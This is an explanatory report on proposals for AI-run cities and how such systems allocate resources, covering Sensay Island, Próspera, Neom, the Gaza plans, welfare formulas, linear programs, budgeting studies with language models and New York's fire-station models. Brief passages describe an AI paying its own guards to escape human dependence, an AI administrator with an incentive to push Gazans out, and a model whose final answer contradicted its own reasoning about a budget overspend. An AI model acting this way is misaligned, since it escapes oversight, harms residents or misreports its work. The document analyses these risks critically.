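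Owning the land also gives a founder power. A landlord sets the rent and chooses the tenants, and in a company town also pays their wages. But an owner can't make law. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the United States Supreme Court sided with a Jehovah's Witness who had handed out leaflets in a town owned by a shipbuilding company, holding that free speech applied there as on any other main street. Owners can still gain public powers through a vote. In May 2025, voters turned SpaceX's launch site in Texas into a city called Starbase, by 212 votes to 6. Most of the electorate worked for SpaceX or had a relative who did. Residents there vote, and Texas keeps final power. A lease that ends with the job is the warning sign, because people who could lose both at once are badly placed to oppose their employer.

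A micronation is a self-declared country that established states do not recognise. The Principality of Sealand, founded in 1967 on a disused naval platform off the English coast, has passports and an American football team, as McBride notes in *He declared a new country governed by AI*. The Montevideo Convention of 1933 lists the usual marks of a state: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to deal with other states. A micronation is cheap to found and requires nobody's permission, but final power stays with the country whose territory it claims, and residents vote only if the founder lets them. Founders who want more than passports tend to go back to working with an established state. The crypto entrepreneur Olivier Janssens, for example, announced a libertarian country in 2017 and now wants a special economic zone on the Caribbean island of Nevis.

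An outside trustee governs a territory for people who are supposed to take it over later. The United Nations did this in Kosovo from 1999 and in East Timor from 1999 to 2002, through administrators who could make law by decree. The East Timorese elected an assembly in 2001 and became independent the next year. Kosovars elected an assembly too, but for years the UN's envoy could overrule it. The case for a trustee is strongest after a war, when no local body can collect taxes or keep order. But a trustee who judges when the residents are ready also decides how long its own rule lasts. An assessor should look for an end date that somebody other than the trustee can enforce.

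### Sensay Island

Sensay Island, a 3.4-square-kilometre island in the Philippine province of Palawan, is the best-known attempt to present AI as a whole government. Dan Thomson, whose London company Sensay makes chatbots that imitate particular people, launched the project in June 2025.

Tech.eu's *Can algorithms rule better than humans?* (2025) describes the island as a purchase. That is doubtful, because the Philippine constitution bars foreigners from owning land, according to the fact-checking site VERA Files. A company can own land if it is at least 60 per cent Filipino-owned. Thomson told McBride, who reported for CNN a year after the launch, that he had a lease and development rights, but he did not respond to a request to confirm the documents. A lease may be lawful, but it would make Thomson a tenant, with no sovereignty to pass on to a council. Sensay nevertheless calls the island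 a "sovereign micronation" on its website, as quoted by NDTV.

The council has 17 members, all listed in *Sensay Island is world's first AI-governed nation* (Palamountain, 2025). They include Marcus Aurelius as president, Winston Churchill as prime minister, Nelson Mandela as justice minister, Florence Nightingale as health minister and T. E. Lawrence as intelligence chief. Sensay trained each model on the person's writings and speeches. None of the 17 is Filipino, and Thomson told Tech.eu that the question had not come up.

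Anyone in the world can apply to be an "e-resident" and put forward a proposal. The AI ministers make their points, review one another's, and vote, and the public can follow the debate. VICE's *Who Needs a Human Government When You Have 17 AI Chatbots?* quotes a different last step from Sensay's website, in which a "consensus protocol" combines the ministers' views into a final decision. A vote picks a winner from proposals that everyone has seen, but a protocol that blends 17 opinions might produce something that no minister proposed, and whoever wrote the protocol would have great influence over the result.

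Having 17 ministers may also improve decisions less than it seems. Suppose each judges a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of the 17 would be right about 80 per cent of the time. If one language model ran all the characters and made the same mistakes in each, the majority would be right 60 per cent of the time, the same as a single minister. Thomson says the replicas leave out their originals' personal grievances. Consistent with this, the AI Churchill told CNN that it and Gandhi were united by principles larger than their disagreements, which removes one reason for having both.

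People carry out the council's decisions. Thomson admits that it is difficult to find someone impartial who will follow every decision exactly, but expects this to get easier once the AI has bank cards and crypto wallets and can hire its own contractors. Until then, the council's decisions aren't binding, because a person always has to choose to act on them. According to To Vima, the planned economy would have two tokens, Wisdom-Credits for public services and SNSY Tokens for international trade.

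The charter also provides for a Human Override Assembly of nine elected residents. According to VICE, it can act against decisions that pose existential risks or "fundamentally contradict human values". Almost nothing a small island does could pose an existential risk, and the second ground is so vague that it is unclear whether it would cover a wrongly refused residence permit. The island's only resident is a groundskeeper called Mike, so unless e-residents count, at least eight of the nine seats cannot be filled.

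About 12,000 people have registered interest, but the island has space for only about 30 villas, mostly for visitors. With four people in each, the villas would house 120 people, equal to 1% of the number registered. Thomson hoped to start with e-residents in summer 2026 and open the residency programme in 2027.

Thomson argues for the project on the grounds that AI ministers have no lobbyists and no private gain to pursue. More cautiously, he also presents them as a think tank for existing governments. Alondra Nelson, a fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, told CNN that a project with a single company and a single founder behind it is deeply anti-democratic, and that its other mechanisms are "just kind of performative". Thomson replied that anyone can nominate any replacement for a minister, including Stalin, and put the choice to a vote. Nelson's argument is stronger, because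 voters who replace Churchill with Stalin still can't replace the company that builds and runs both. The project looks harmless as a public experiment in AI advice, and it may be useful.

### Nevada's Innovation Zones

In early 2021 Governor Steve Sisolak of Nevada proposed letting companies form local governments on land they owned. Under his draft bill, a company that owned at least 50,000 acres of empty land in one county could apply for an Innovation Zone if it invested $250 million and promised $1 billion more over ten years. The zone would start out under the county and later separate from it, with a three-member board that had a county's powers over taxes, courts and schools. The obvious applicant was Blockchains, which owned about 67,000 acres east of Reno and planned a city of some 36,000 people.

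Governor Sisolak wanted new industries without more tax breaks after the pandemic had emptied the casinos. Because the land had no voters yet, he would have appointed the first board, and the company, Blockchains, could have suggested names. The board would have written the rules before the first residents arrived. Storey County, where most of the land lies, objected to a separate government within its borders, and other critics asked where a desert city would get its water. Sisolak settled for a study in April, legislators never formally introduced the bill, and Blockchains withdrew that October.

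### Próspera in Honduras

Honduras made such a grant and has spent years trying to take it back. In October 2012, the Supreme Court struck down the country's first law for privately run zones, which drew on Romer's idea. Congress then removed four of the judges and passed a similar scheme in 2013, according to PeaceLink's critical history, *Torna l'offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*. The new zones, known as ZEDEs from their Spanish initials, could set their own taxes and regulations and use their own courts. A committee appointed by the national government supervised them.

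Próspera, on the island of Roatán, was the first to open. La diaria's *Próspera* reports that it started with about $120 million in capital, some of it from Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman. Residents can vote, but under the zone's charter the company appoints four of the nine council members and a measure needs six votes, so the five elected members cannot pass anything without the support of a company appointee.

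Próspera's chief executive, Erick Brimen, told La Prensa in *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal* that the zone had about 600 firms and 3,500 jobs at its height. People in the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock protested in 2020 that nobody had consulted them about its founding. Fernando García Rodríguez, the last government's commissioner against the zones, calls Próspera a state within a state.

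Congress repealed the law in 2022. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start because they conflicted with the constitution's rules on territory, justice and economic planning (Diario UNO, *La ciudad privada de América Latina*). The companies are still operating, but without the legal regime that attracted them.

They have also taken Honduras to international arbitration. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) put the claim at $10.7 billion in June, but La Prensa has since reported it as $1.63 billion, about $150 for every person in Honduras. Brimen argues that the zone law promised at least ten years of transition and that investment treaties protect existing investors for fifty years. Juan Carlos Barrientos, a constitutional lawyer, answers that the court may annul a law retroactively and that nobody has expropriated any property. He accepts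 that the investors have grounds to sue, but says they must prove their loss.

In September 2026 the attorney general's office filed a criminal complaint against Alberto Hernández Franks and a colleague for treason and usurping public functions, according to Quintero's *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera* (2026). Hernández Franks had taken an oath as Próspera's "civil prosecutor". The company replied that it was not a party to the complaint. It proposed talks to establish which rules now apply to it and promised to invest more than $1 billion if it can reach an agreement, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026).

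Próspera, a zone in Honduras, is the best evidence on what happens after a state grants governing authority, although AI does not govern it. Honduras used its legal power to end the zone, but four years after the repeal, the zone's officials were still swearing in a prosecutor.

### Neom and The Line

In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman both grants the authority to found a city and receives it. He launched Neom in 2017 to help move the economy away from oil, and he chairs both the development company and the state fund that owns it. Residents would have no vote on who governs. The Line, Neom's most famous part, was planned as a car-free city for nine million people between two mirrored walls 170 kilometres long. AI would run its services using data about nearly everything residents did.

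The objections concern surveillance and the people who already lived there. The state cleared villages of the Howeitat tribe, and in 2020 security forces shot dead Abdul Rahim al-Huwaiti, who had refused to leave. Engineering and financial problems then hurt the plan more than its critics had. Tech.eu reported that by September 2025 builders were working on only about 2.5 kilometres, and the target for 2030 had fallen from 1.5 million residents to about 300,000. Even that looks optimistic, since 2.5 kilometres would hold about 132,000 people at the original density of roughly 53,000 per kilometre. The state fund suspended work on The Line that month. In January 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that a redesign would make Neom far smaller and turn part of it over to data centres.

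### The plans for Gaza

In the other cases people could stay away, but the plans for Gaza concern about two million people who already live there, most of them among ruins. Two leaked proposals combine rule by outsiders with digital control of daily life.

The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that staff of Boston Consulting Group had modelled the finances of a postwar Gaza for a group of Israeli businessmen. On 31 August the *Washington Post* published the 38-page prospectus for the scheme, the Gaza Reconstitution, Economic Acceleration and Transformation Trust, or GREAT Trust. Under the plan, the United States would administer Gaza for about ten years, until a "reformed and deradicalized" Palestinian body could take over. There would be six to eight new "AI-powered" cities, with an ID-based AI system running their services and economy. Landowners would exchange redevelopment rights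 for digital tokens, redeemable later for a flat. Anyone who left Gaza would receive $5,000 and help with rent and food.

The planners argued that private money could rebuild quickly where no government could, and they expected nearly a fourfold return on $100 billion. The legal group Trial International called their proposal a plan for mass deportation. It is also unclear how freely anyone can choose to leave a place without houses. The finances make this worse, because the planners calculated that each departure would save the trust $23,000. If a quarter of the population left, the trust would save about $11.5 billion. An AI meant to keep the trust's costs down would have a strong reason to encourage people to go. Boston Consulting Group disowned the work and dismissed two partners.

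President Trump's twenty-point plan for Gaza of September 2025 includes a special economic zone and a promise that nobody will have to leave. In November the UN Security Council endorsed a Board of Peace, chaired by Trump, to oversee Gaza until the end of 2027, alongside an international force and a committee of Palestinian technocrats to run daily services. The Council approved rule by an outside trustee, without a vote by Gazans, but it did not approve cities run by AI.

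The second leak concerns Rafah, in the part of Gaza that Israel's army holds. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported on blueprints for a "planned community" there, which planners had discussed at an American-led military coordination centre in Israel. The United Arab Emirates would pay for it. Residents would get running water, schools and health care if they passed security vetting and gave biometric data. They would use electronic wallets in shekels, and could come and go, subject to checks. The planners wanted to keep weapons out and stop money and goods from reaching Hamas. The objection is that people who need water are hardly free to refuse a fingerprint scan. The blueprint left the vetting to people, but an AI administrator could equally use fingerprint scanners and wallets that an operator can block.

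### Telling a publicity project from a transfer of power

Announcements are a poor guide to whether power would change hands, since Sensay Island has a president and a defence minister while the Rafah blueprint has neither. Four things do show this, and an assessor can ask for documents on each.

- **Territory.** Ask for the land title or lease, and for the law that lets the founder make rules there. Sensay has produced no lease. Próspera has land but has lost its law.
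- **Residents.** Count the people who sleep there and would have trouble leaving. Registrations of interest and e-residents don't count, because they can close the browser.
- **Budget.** Find out who can tax, charge for water or stop a payment. A founder who pays for everything can also stop paying.
- **Control of force.** Ask who comes when a resident refuses to obey, and who commands them.

| Project | Territory | Residents | Budget | Control of force | Stage reached |
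|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensay Island | Lease claimed, papers not shown | One groundskeeper | The company; tokens planned | The Philippine state | Chatbots and a website |
| Nevada zones | Company land | None | A county's taxes | A county's powers | Dropped in 2021 |
| Próspera | Company land; zone law void | About 1,700, by its own count | Its own taxes, now without legal basis | Private guards, under Honduran criminal law | Operating, in dispute |
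| The Line | State land | None | Saudi state fund | The Saudi state | Suspended in 2025, then under redesign |
| GREAT Trust | All of Gaza | About two million | Investors and land tokens | Israel and private contractors | Leaked proposal |
| Rafah community | Land the Israeli army holds | Vetted Palestinians | The Emirates, if they pay | Israel, at least around the site | Leaked blueprint |

Force deserves the most weight because whoever controls it can usually get the other three. States also react fastest when someone else claims it. Honduras tolerated Próspera's companies for two years after the court's ruling, but went to the criminal prosecutors once the zone appointed a prosecutor of its own.

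A publicity project can also turn into a real one in small steps. For Sensay, the step to watch is giving the AI a bank card. If the AI can pay contractors, it can also pay security guards, and the island's council would no longer depend on finding someone willing to follow its decisions to the letter.

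## Choosing the city's goal and dividing its resources

A founder with the authority to govern must still give the system a goal. A computer cannot maximise "a good life for everyone" until someone turns the phrase into an objective function, which means scoring how each household fares and combining the scores into one number. How the scores are combined is more than a technical choice, because it can determine which households go without heating.

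### Adding up a town

Suppose three flats share a limited supply of fuel, and the system scores each flat by its daily hours of heating. A well-insulated flat gets more hours from the same amount of fuel than a draughty one, so the total hours depend on how the system divides the fuel. The system can choose among three plans.

| Plan | Insulated flat | Ordinary flat | Draughty flat | Sum | Worst off | Product |
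|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 14 | 6 | 2 | 22 | 2 | 168 |
| Q | 9 | 6 | 4 | 19 | 4 | 216 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 125 |

A system that maximises total welfare, as Jeremy Bentham's utilitarians would, chooses plan P. It counts every hour equally, whoever enjoys it, and sends no fuel where it would do little good. But the draughty flat gets only two hours under this plan, and the system would give it none if that raised the total.

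A system that maximises the welfare of the worst off picks plan R. People associate this rule with the philosopher John Rawls, although he applied it to basic goods such as income and opportunity, not welfare. The rule protects whoever is worst off, but others sometimes lose absurdly more than that person gains. If one flat is almost impossible to heat, the system will take hours of warmth from every other flat to give that one a few more minutes.

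The product of welfares, which comes from John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, is highest under plan Q. Multiplying gives equal weight to equal proportional gains, so raising the draughty flat from two hours to three counts as much as raising the ordinary flat from six to nine. This is an attractive compromise, but any plan that leaves one flat with nothing scores zero, so the formula can't distinguish it from a plan that leaves all three flats with nothing.

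Transport planners face the same choice. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) scored 27 combinations of bus fare, sales tax and driver fee in a model city. It used two formulas, one for the total utility of all travellers and one for the utility of the most disadvantaged traveller. Utility here means how well a person's own preferences are met. The study also had language models play residents of Chicago and Houston in a mock referendum on the same policies. The simulated votes mostly matched the formulas' results, but were less favourable to taxes than either formula.

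An AI can search for the best policy under any of these formulas, but the search does not determine which formula to use. Researchers have had AI systems learn whole tax schedules this way in simulated economies.

### A small change in a weight

Most towns have too many households to compare plans one at a time, so planners often use a linear program. It maximises a weighted total when resource use rises in proportion to the amount of each activity.

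For example, a town might have 100 units of water and 60 of power to divide between two districts, A and B. Each household served in A needs 2 units of water and 1 of power, and each household served in B needs 1 of each. A household in A counts for 3 points and a household in B for 2, perhaps because families in A are larger. If the system serves *a* households in A and *b* in B, it has to maximise 3*a* + 2*b* while keeping 2*a* + *b* at or below 100 and *a* + *b* at or below 60.

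In a linear program, at least one best plan always lies at a corner of the range of possible plans, so the town needs to check only a few plans. If it serves only A, the water runs out at 50 households and the score is 150. If it serves only B, the power runs out at 60 households and the score is 120. Serving 40 households in A and 20 in B uses up both resources and scores 160, the highest possible score.

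By the same calculation, one more unit of water would let the town serve 41 households in A and 19 in B, scoring 161 points. One more unit of power would let it serve 39 in A and 22 in B, also scoring 161. Each resource therefore has a shadow price of 1, and a founder who has money for one more unit should buy whichever is cheaper.

Now suppose that somebody revises B's weight and changes nothing else.

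| Weight of B | Best plan (A, B) | Score | Shadow price of water | Shadow price of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40, 20 | 160 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.9 | 40, 20 | 178 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| 3.1 | 0, 60 | 186 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 3.1, with at least 30 served in A | 30, 30 | 183 | 0 | 3.1 |

Raising the weight from 2.9 to 3.1 cuts off all 40 households in A, even though no pump has failed, and leaves 40 units of water unused. This jump is hard to predict because any weight between 1.5 and 3 gives the same plan. An engineer who raised the weight from 2 to 2.9 as a test would see no effect and might reasonably conclude that the weight hardly matters.

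Guaranteeing supply to at least 30 households in A prevents this and lowers the score by 3 points out of 186, less than 2 per cent. Maximising a weighted product of the numbers served in each district would also have softened the jump, since the same change of weight would move A from about 30.5 households to 29.5.

The computer solves every version correctly, but what happens to district A depends on who chose the weight of 3.1 and whether anyone had the right to insist on a minimum. Residents can argue about a minimum more easily than a weight because they understand what "at least thirty homes in A" would mean for them. Minimums can also conflict. Promising power to 30 households in A and 40 in B would take 70 units, more than the town has, so the people who approve the promises should also decide which one takes priority.

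The quantities in the program are also estimates. If households in A used 2.2 units of water instead of 2, the best plan at the original weights would serve 33 of them, not 40. Yan and colleagues cite a finding by Bent Flyvbjerg and others that about 85 per cent of rail projects missed their demand forecasts by more than 20 per cent. An assessor should ask the founder to rerun the model with each weight and estimate changed by 10 per cent, and to show who loses service in each run. It is a bad sign if nobody outside the engineering team can say what the weights are.

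### Why residents exaggerate

The program treated each district's needs as known, but in a real town some of that information comes from people who gain by misreporting it. Suppose two districts each need 60 units of water, the town has 100, and the system divides it in proportion to stated need. If both are honest, each gets 50. If one claims 120, it gets about 67 and leaves the other with 33. If both claim 120 the next month, each gets 50 again, but the system no longer has accurate figures for either district's needs. This can happen without greed, since a cautious manager who fears running short will also inflate the figure.

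Metering doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate need. If the system infers need from past consumption, residents have a reason to waste water before the next review. Soviet factory managers similarly hid spare capacity, because a good year brought a higher target the next year.

Setting the same cap for every household removes the incentive to exaggerate. Each household gets what it asks for up to the cap, which the system sets so that supply runs out exactly. With 100 units and three households that need 20, 50 and 60, the cap is 40 and they get 20, 40 and 40. The household that needs 50 gains nothing by claiming 90, because the cap would still be 40. But the cap applies equally to a garden hose and a dialysis machine, so a town that uses one needs exemptions for medical need and someone to check the medical certificates.

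Prices also discourage exaggeration, because people must pay for what they claim. They let residents act on knowledge that the system lacks. A family that doesn't mind cold bedrooms can spend its money on something else without explaining why. In the two-district example, if each unit of water and power is priced at 1 credit, serving a household costs 3 credits in A and 2 in B, exactly what each household is worth in the objective function. A price list can therefore allocate much of what a plan would otherwise have to. But willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need. Giving everyone equal credits, as in Brain's *Manna*, fixes only part of this, because a sick resident may need twice the power to live equally well.

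An auction would suit the only house on a headland. In the sealed auction that the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values the house at 80 credits should bid 80. Bidding 70 wouldn't save them anything, since the winner's own bid doesn't set the price, and they would lose the house if a rival bid 75. Bidding 90 would change the outcome only if the highest rival bid were between 80 and 90, and then they would pay more than the house is worth to them. This reasoning fails if bidders collude, which is easier in a small town where everyone knows who wants the house.

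A town won't want to sell some goods, such as school places. It can assign these with a matching rule, which works from ranked lists. Until 2005, Boston gave each school's places first to the children who had ranked it top. A family that named a popular school and missed out could find its second choice already full, so well-informed parents listed a safe school first. The city replaced the rule with deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley had described in 1962. Each child applies to their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected children apply to their next choice, and a school can drop a child if one with higher priority applies. Because no place is final until the process ends, a family loses nothing by ranking an ambitious choice first.

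These rules work because each handles a narrow kind of problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that general voting rules can't avoid rewarding insincerity: if a vote has three or more possible outcomes, any rule that isn't a dictatorship will sometimes reward a person for voting insincerely. An assessor can at least look for signs of misreporting, such as stated needs that climb while metered use stays flat, or a jump in consumption just before allowances reset.

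### Budgets by vote, and by language model

Residents of Porto Alegre in Brazil began deciding part of the city budget in 1989, and many cities now use some form of participatory budgeting. Residents propose projects and vote on them, and the city funds a set it can afford. A common method is to rank projects by votes per unit of cost and fund them in that order until the money runs out.

That method can shut out a minority. Suppose a town has 60 voters in the north and 40 in the south, who each approve all the projects in their own half and no others. If the budget covers ten projects of equal cost, all ten go to the north, because each northern project gets 60 votes and each southern one gets 40. The method of equal shares, which the Polish town of Wieliczka used in 2023, gives each voter an equal part of the budget to pool with others who approve the same projects. In this example, the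 north would get six projects and the south four. Including the south would lower total approvals from 600 to 520.

In *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, Thach, Sha and Chan (2026) note that earlier work has proved a trade-off between utility and fairness in participatory budgeting rules. They use a language model inside an evolutionary search to design new rules. Having the model design a rule instead of allocating the budget itself is promising because a town can publish the rule and test it on past elections before relying on it.

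In another approach, the model makes the allocation itself. Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, gave three open language models 24 small budgeting problems, each with 10 or 20 projects, about 75 voters and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. The voters were real people recruited through an online work platform. The models received the votes as numbers, as plain English sentences, or not at all. Without the votes, they had to infer voters' preferences from age, sex and education. Depending on the prompt, the models had to follow the votes-per-cost method exactly, treat the task as an optimisation, or build the answer from several smaller sets of projects.

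On average, 80 per cent of the answers stayed within budget and followed the required format with numerical votes, compared with 75 per cent with votes in plain English and 72 per cent with no votes. The allocations achieved about two-thirds of the utility of the votes-per-cost method, which takes a few lines of code. The best combination, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with numerical votes and the optimisation prompt, reached 90 per cent.

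Some of the failures were odd. Meta's Llama 3.1 chose five projects costing over $815,000 against a budget of $500,000. In its written reasoning, it identified the overspend and cut the list to three, but its final answer still contained all five. If that answer had been binding, the city would have ordered them all. On another problem, the same model stopped after spending $137,000, while the simple method would have spent $481,400.

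These models date from 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026. A current agent could run the votes-per-cost code, so the arithmetic errors are weak evidence of how a system installed today would perform. The result without votes matters more, because it might lead a founder to conclude that elections are unnecessary. Guessing from demographics, the models reached 68 per cent of the benchmark utility, slightly more than the 67 per cent they reached with the actual numerical votes.

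The comparison doesn't support that. The simple method did much better with the votes, which shows that the models used them poorly. The guesses also overlapped with what people had voted for by only 49 to 73 per cent on the measure that covered the more popular projects. A model given only a voter's age and education can't determine whether that voter wants a ramp at the library. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) uses language models for a more modest task, forecasting how many votes each proposal in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw would get, to help narrow the list before residents vote.

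Votes in plain English let people describe needs that no form has a box for, but they also bring back the problem of exaggeration. Nobody can yet prove that a language model's allocation rewards honesty, as one can for a common cap, and residents would soon learn which phrases get money.

### What more computing can settle

Economists have debated for a century whether a central body could plan a whole economy. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that it could not do so rationally. A planner can count tonnes of steel and hours of work, but needs a common unit to judge whether they are better used on a dam or a railway. Prices supply that unit, and Mises thought that machines and land would have meaningful prices only if private owners traded them.

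Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short and lowering the price of anything that piled up. Friedrich Hayek pointed out in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and short-lived, such as a foreman's sense that a pump is about to fail. Nobody can collect all of it in time, but prices let people act on it without reporting it. In the 1960s, Lange wrote that a computer could now solve the planners' equations in less than a second.

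Lange was largely right about the equations, at least for a town. Planning ten goods for 4,000 homes in each hour of a day takes 960,000 variables, which ordinary software can handle if the problem is linear. Shadow prices also let planners compare goods in a common unit without any trade. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out the basics of this in 1939 and later shared a Nobel prize for it. Sensors and language models further weaken Hayek's objection, since a system can monitor the pump or ask the foreman about it.

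But more computing power doesn't make the foreman answer honestly if an honest answer brings him a higher target. It also can't collect knowledge that doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows whether a town wants a second bakery until someone opens one, and a private baker has a strong reason to be careful because the baker's own money is at risk. More computing power also doesn't determine how much weight each of the city's goals should get. Market prices reflect what people will give up, even though some have more to spend than others, while shadow prices reflect whatever the objective function counts.

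Mises's argument is weaker against an enclosed town than against a planned world. Mises accepted that a public enterprise surrounded by markets can use their prices, and a town that buys its pipes and medicines from outside can do the same. His argument still applies to things that people trade only inside the boundary, such as housing and local labour, which have no outside price.

Chile's Cybersyn project is poor evidence for or against letting computers allocate resources, though both sides often cite it as proof. Salvador Allende's government had nationalised many factories and in 1971 asked the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help coordinate them. Factories sent daily production figures to Santiago by telex, and software flagged unusual changes. Managers had some time to fix a problem before their superiors were told. During a strike by truck owners in October 1972, officials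 used the telex network to find out where goods were short and which trucks were still running. People made every decision, using Cybersyn's output as advice. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could judge whether it improved the economy.

### The fire stations of New York

In a longer test in New York City, officials did act on the models' recommendations. In 1968 the city partnered with RAND, a think tank that had worked mainly for the air force, and made the fire department one of the partnership's first projects. Fire alarms had risen from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the number of firefighters had barely changed. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) is partly a first-hand account of what followed, since Peter Kolesar was on the team.

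The department's aim was to save lives and property, but the analysts measured response time, the minutes it took a fire company (a crew with its engine or ladder truck) to arrive. In a 1975 account quoted by Thomson (2012) in *Fire Engineering*, the team presumed that faster responses would mean fewer deaths and less damage, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". The city had 375 companies and 310 fire deaths in 1970, the worst year. Deaths alone were too few to judge reliably whether one station was in the right place, but the team could estimate response time for every alarm.

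The team found that the average distance to a fire varies with the square root of the area divided by the number of available companies. Losing one company therefore lengthens the average trip by about 15 per cent in a district with 4 available, but by about 3 per cent in a district of the same size with 16. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) also allowed for the alarm rate and the time spent on each alarm, because companies already at a fire can't answer another. The team compared districts with similar hazard ratings.

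Still, cutting a fire company tends to raise response times least where companies are close together, and the city had put them close together because those districts had many fires. Thomson explains that adding companies to such districts lowers response times there, which then makes the same districts look like the best places to cut when money runs short.

In November 1972 the department disbanded six companies and moved seven. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, the team's 1975 account, puts the savings from this and a new dispatch policy at over $5 million a year. A budget crisis brought more closures, and by 1978 the city had shut 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies, according to Green and Kolesar. The firefighters' union and the affected neighbourhoods sued, but the strength of the analysis helped the city win. The analysts had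 also found that the city kept the same number of companies on duty all day, even though fires peaked in the evening. The union defeated every proposal to change that, so the city acted on the findings that met weaker opposition.

Building fires across the city reached 56,810 in 1976, and the Bronx lost about 303,000 residents between 1970 and 1980. Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, blame the cuts for an epidemic of fires and abandoned buildings. Wallace (1988), in *A Synergism of Plagues*, studied how the loss of housing might have helped HIV spread in the Bronx. The Wallaces objected to the models mainly because RAND judged fire protection by calculated travel time instead of recorded deaths, injuries and damage.

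Almost every part of this account is disputed. The Wallaces count 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975. Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe, apparently a relative of the fire chief who made the decisions, counts 28 disbanded and 23 opened between 1965 and 1977, though her borough figures for openings add up to 21. Part of the gap depends on whether moving a crew counts as closing it. Gizmodo, summarising Joe Flood's book *The Fires*, reports that seven census tracts had lost 97 per cent of their buildings by 1980. Wolfe, in *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, responds that a tract where Flood found nine buildings left standing had 1,009 housing units in the 1980 census, more than in 1970. Wolfe is not neutral, but readers can check her census figures. She also notes that fire deaths fell to 245 in 1975, the year she gives as the peak for fires.

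In 1980, RAND's defenders replied to the Wallaces in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, complaining that the Wallaces were repeating old allegations. Other defenders point out that later measurements confirmed the model's travel-time predictions, but those measurements don't show that travel time was a good guide to what burned.

Insurance is a rival explanation for the fires. From 1968 many states set up FAIR plans, which insured buildings that private insurers had refused, sometimes for more than their market value. *The Bronx Is Burning* (Ellen, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) compares neighbourhoods in 26 cities, in states with and without early plans, and estimates that the affected neighbourhoods lost 313 older homes per census tract, about 30 per cent of the 1950 stock. The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?* reviews a book by the historian Bench Ansfield, who puts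 most of the blame on landlords who burned their buildings for the insurance money.

Alarms had nearly doubled before the first fire company closed, so the closures can't have started the fires. The insurance study doesn't rule out that they made the fires worse, because a building set alight by its owner still burns longer if the nearest fire company has closed. The closures probably did some harm in the districts that lost companies, but nobody has established how much.

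Some officials may also have had a different aim. In 1976 the city's housing administrator, Roger Starr, proposed "planned shrinkage", which meant speeding up the decline of failing neighbourhoods so that the city could concentrate its services elsewhere. The Wallaces believe the city had already been doing this for years. If so, response time gave officials a technical justification for a policy they would have found hard to defend openly. Residents could not have learned the officials' aim from the published averages, which would have looked the same either way.

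Kenneth Rider, one of the RAND analysts, later built a model with an adjustable number that set how far to favour a low average travel time across the city over equal travel times between districts. Managers could see a range of allocations and choose one, which is a good way to make the trade-off visible. But the model only compared travel times, so adjusting the number could not have shown managers that travel time was the wrong measure.

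An assessor can test for this by mapping the system's measure alongside the harm it is supposed to prevent. Thomson did this for New York's fire company closures of 2003 and those proposed in 2011, and found that 21 of the 26 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls.

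## Making a machine's decisions binding

If a program reassigns all of district A's water to district B, residents of A lose nothing until a person or a device acts on the output. An output can become binding on residents in three ways. A law can give it force, so that allocating a household no water counts as an official decision. Connected systems can carry it out, for example by closing the household's valve. Or officials can follow it every time, as when a clerk signs every list of allocations without changing it.

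Legal authority, automatic control of equipment and officials' habit of agreeing with the system differ for residents mainly in how a mistake gets undone. A court can strip a decision of its legal force, but if the system has shut a valve, someone still has to open it. Officials can stop agreeing with the system at any time, provided that the clerk still knows how to draw up a list by hand. Many systems combine all three, so a system's outputs may be binding in practice even if an assessor finds no law behind it.

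### What European law allows

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. In the first two cases the person can demand that a human step in. A government can therefore automate these decisions, but it needs a law to do so. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the right as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and letting companies automate a contract decision even where a person could have made it.

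Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, has let authorities issue some decisions entirely by machine. Another legal provision must permit it, and the case must leave neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice between several lawful outcomes, and a margin of assessment is leeway in judging whether a vague condition applies. A rule that every flat with a registered dialysis machine keeps its power leaves neither, but if a rule says the authority "may" spare households in "particular hardship", the word "may" could leave discretion and "particular hardship" could leave a margin of assessment.

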